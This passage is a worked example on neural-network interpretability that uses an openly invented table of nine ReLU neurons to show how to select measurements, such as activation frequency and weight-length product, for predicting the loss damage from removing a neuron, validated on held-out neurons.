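5. Choose an outcome, such as the damage from removing a neuron. Keep a measurement only if adding it improves predictions of that outcome for neurons that weren't used to fit the prediction.

Here are invented measurements for nine ReLU neurons from one layer of a network trained without weight decay. Damage is the increase in loss, in thousandths, when we remove the neuron.

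| Neuron | Fan-in | Active | Silent | Length of w_in | Length of w_out | Average pre-activation (in standard deviations) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 | 2% | 98% | 1 | 3 | −2.9 | 8 |
| B | 1,024 | 4% | 96% | 2 | 0.5 | −2.8 | 4 |
| C | 1,024 | 6% | 94% | 4 | 0.5 | −2.1 | 6 |
| D | 1,024 | 8% | 92% | 1 | 2 | −1.9 | 8 |
| E | 1,024 | 10% | 90% | 0.5 | 2 | −1.2 | 8 |
| F | 1,024 | 12% | 88% | 2 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 11 |
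| G | 1,024 | 5% | 95% | 3 | 1 | −2.6 | 9 |
| H | 1,024 | 9% | 91% | 1 | 1 | −1.4 | 6 |
| I | 1,024 | 3% | 97% | 4 | 0.5 | −2.8 | 6 |

All nine neurons come from the same layer, so we can compare them directly. We drop fan-in because the architecture fixes it, and the silent share because it is 100% minus the active share. We replace the two lengths with their product, which is 3 for neurons A, F and G, 2 for C, D and I, and 1 for B, E and H.

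That leaves the activation frequency, the product of the lengths and the average pre-activation. Among neurons A to F, frequency and average pre-activation have a rank correlation of 1, so one of them may be unnecessary. Frequency and the product have a rank correlation of 0.

We then fit linear predictions of damage to neurons A to F and test them on G, H and I:

| Measurements used | Average error on G, H and I |
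|---|---|
| None (predict the average damage for A to F) | 1.5 |
| Frequency | 1.6 |
| Product | 0.7 |
| Product and frequency | 0.4 |
| Product, frequency and average pre-activation | 0.8 |

Frequency is useless alone but improves the prediction when we add it to the product, so we would have wrongly discarded it if we had tested measurements only one at a time. Adding the average pre-activation reduces the sum of squared errors on neurons A to F from 3.2 to 2.5 but makes the prediction worse on the new neurons, so we keep only the product and the frequency. We need to hold some neurons back because extra measurements never worsen a least-squares fit on the neurons used to calculate it.

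With only nine neurons, one unusual value could change this choice, so a real test would need far more neurons and several random splits. The choice also applies only to predicting overall damage, and a measurement that doesn't help with that might still predict damage to a particular class.

Redundant neurons can also distort the test. If G were a copy of A, predicting the damage from removing G would be little evidence of how well the method works on new neurons, so near-duplicates should be on the same side of the split. Removing one copy can also do little damage because the others compensate, so in a layer with many duplicates, Neuron Shapley values would be a better outcome than the damage from removing one neuron at a time.
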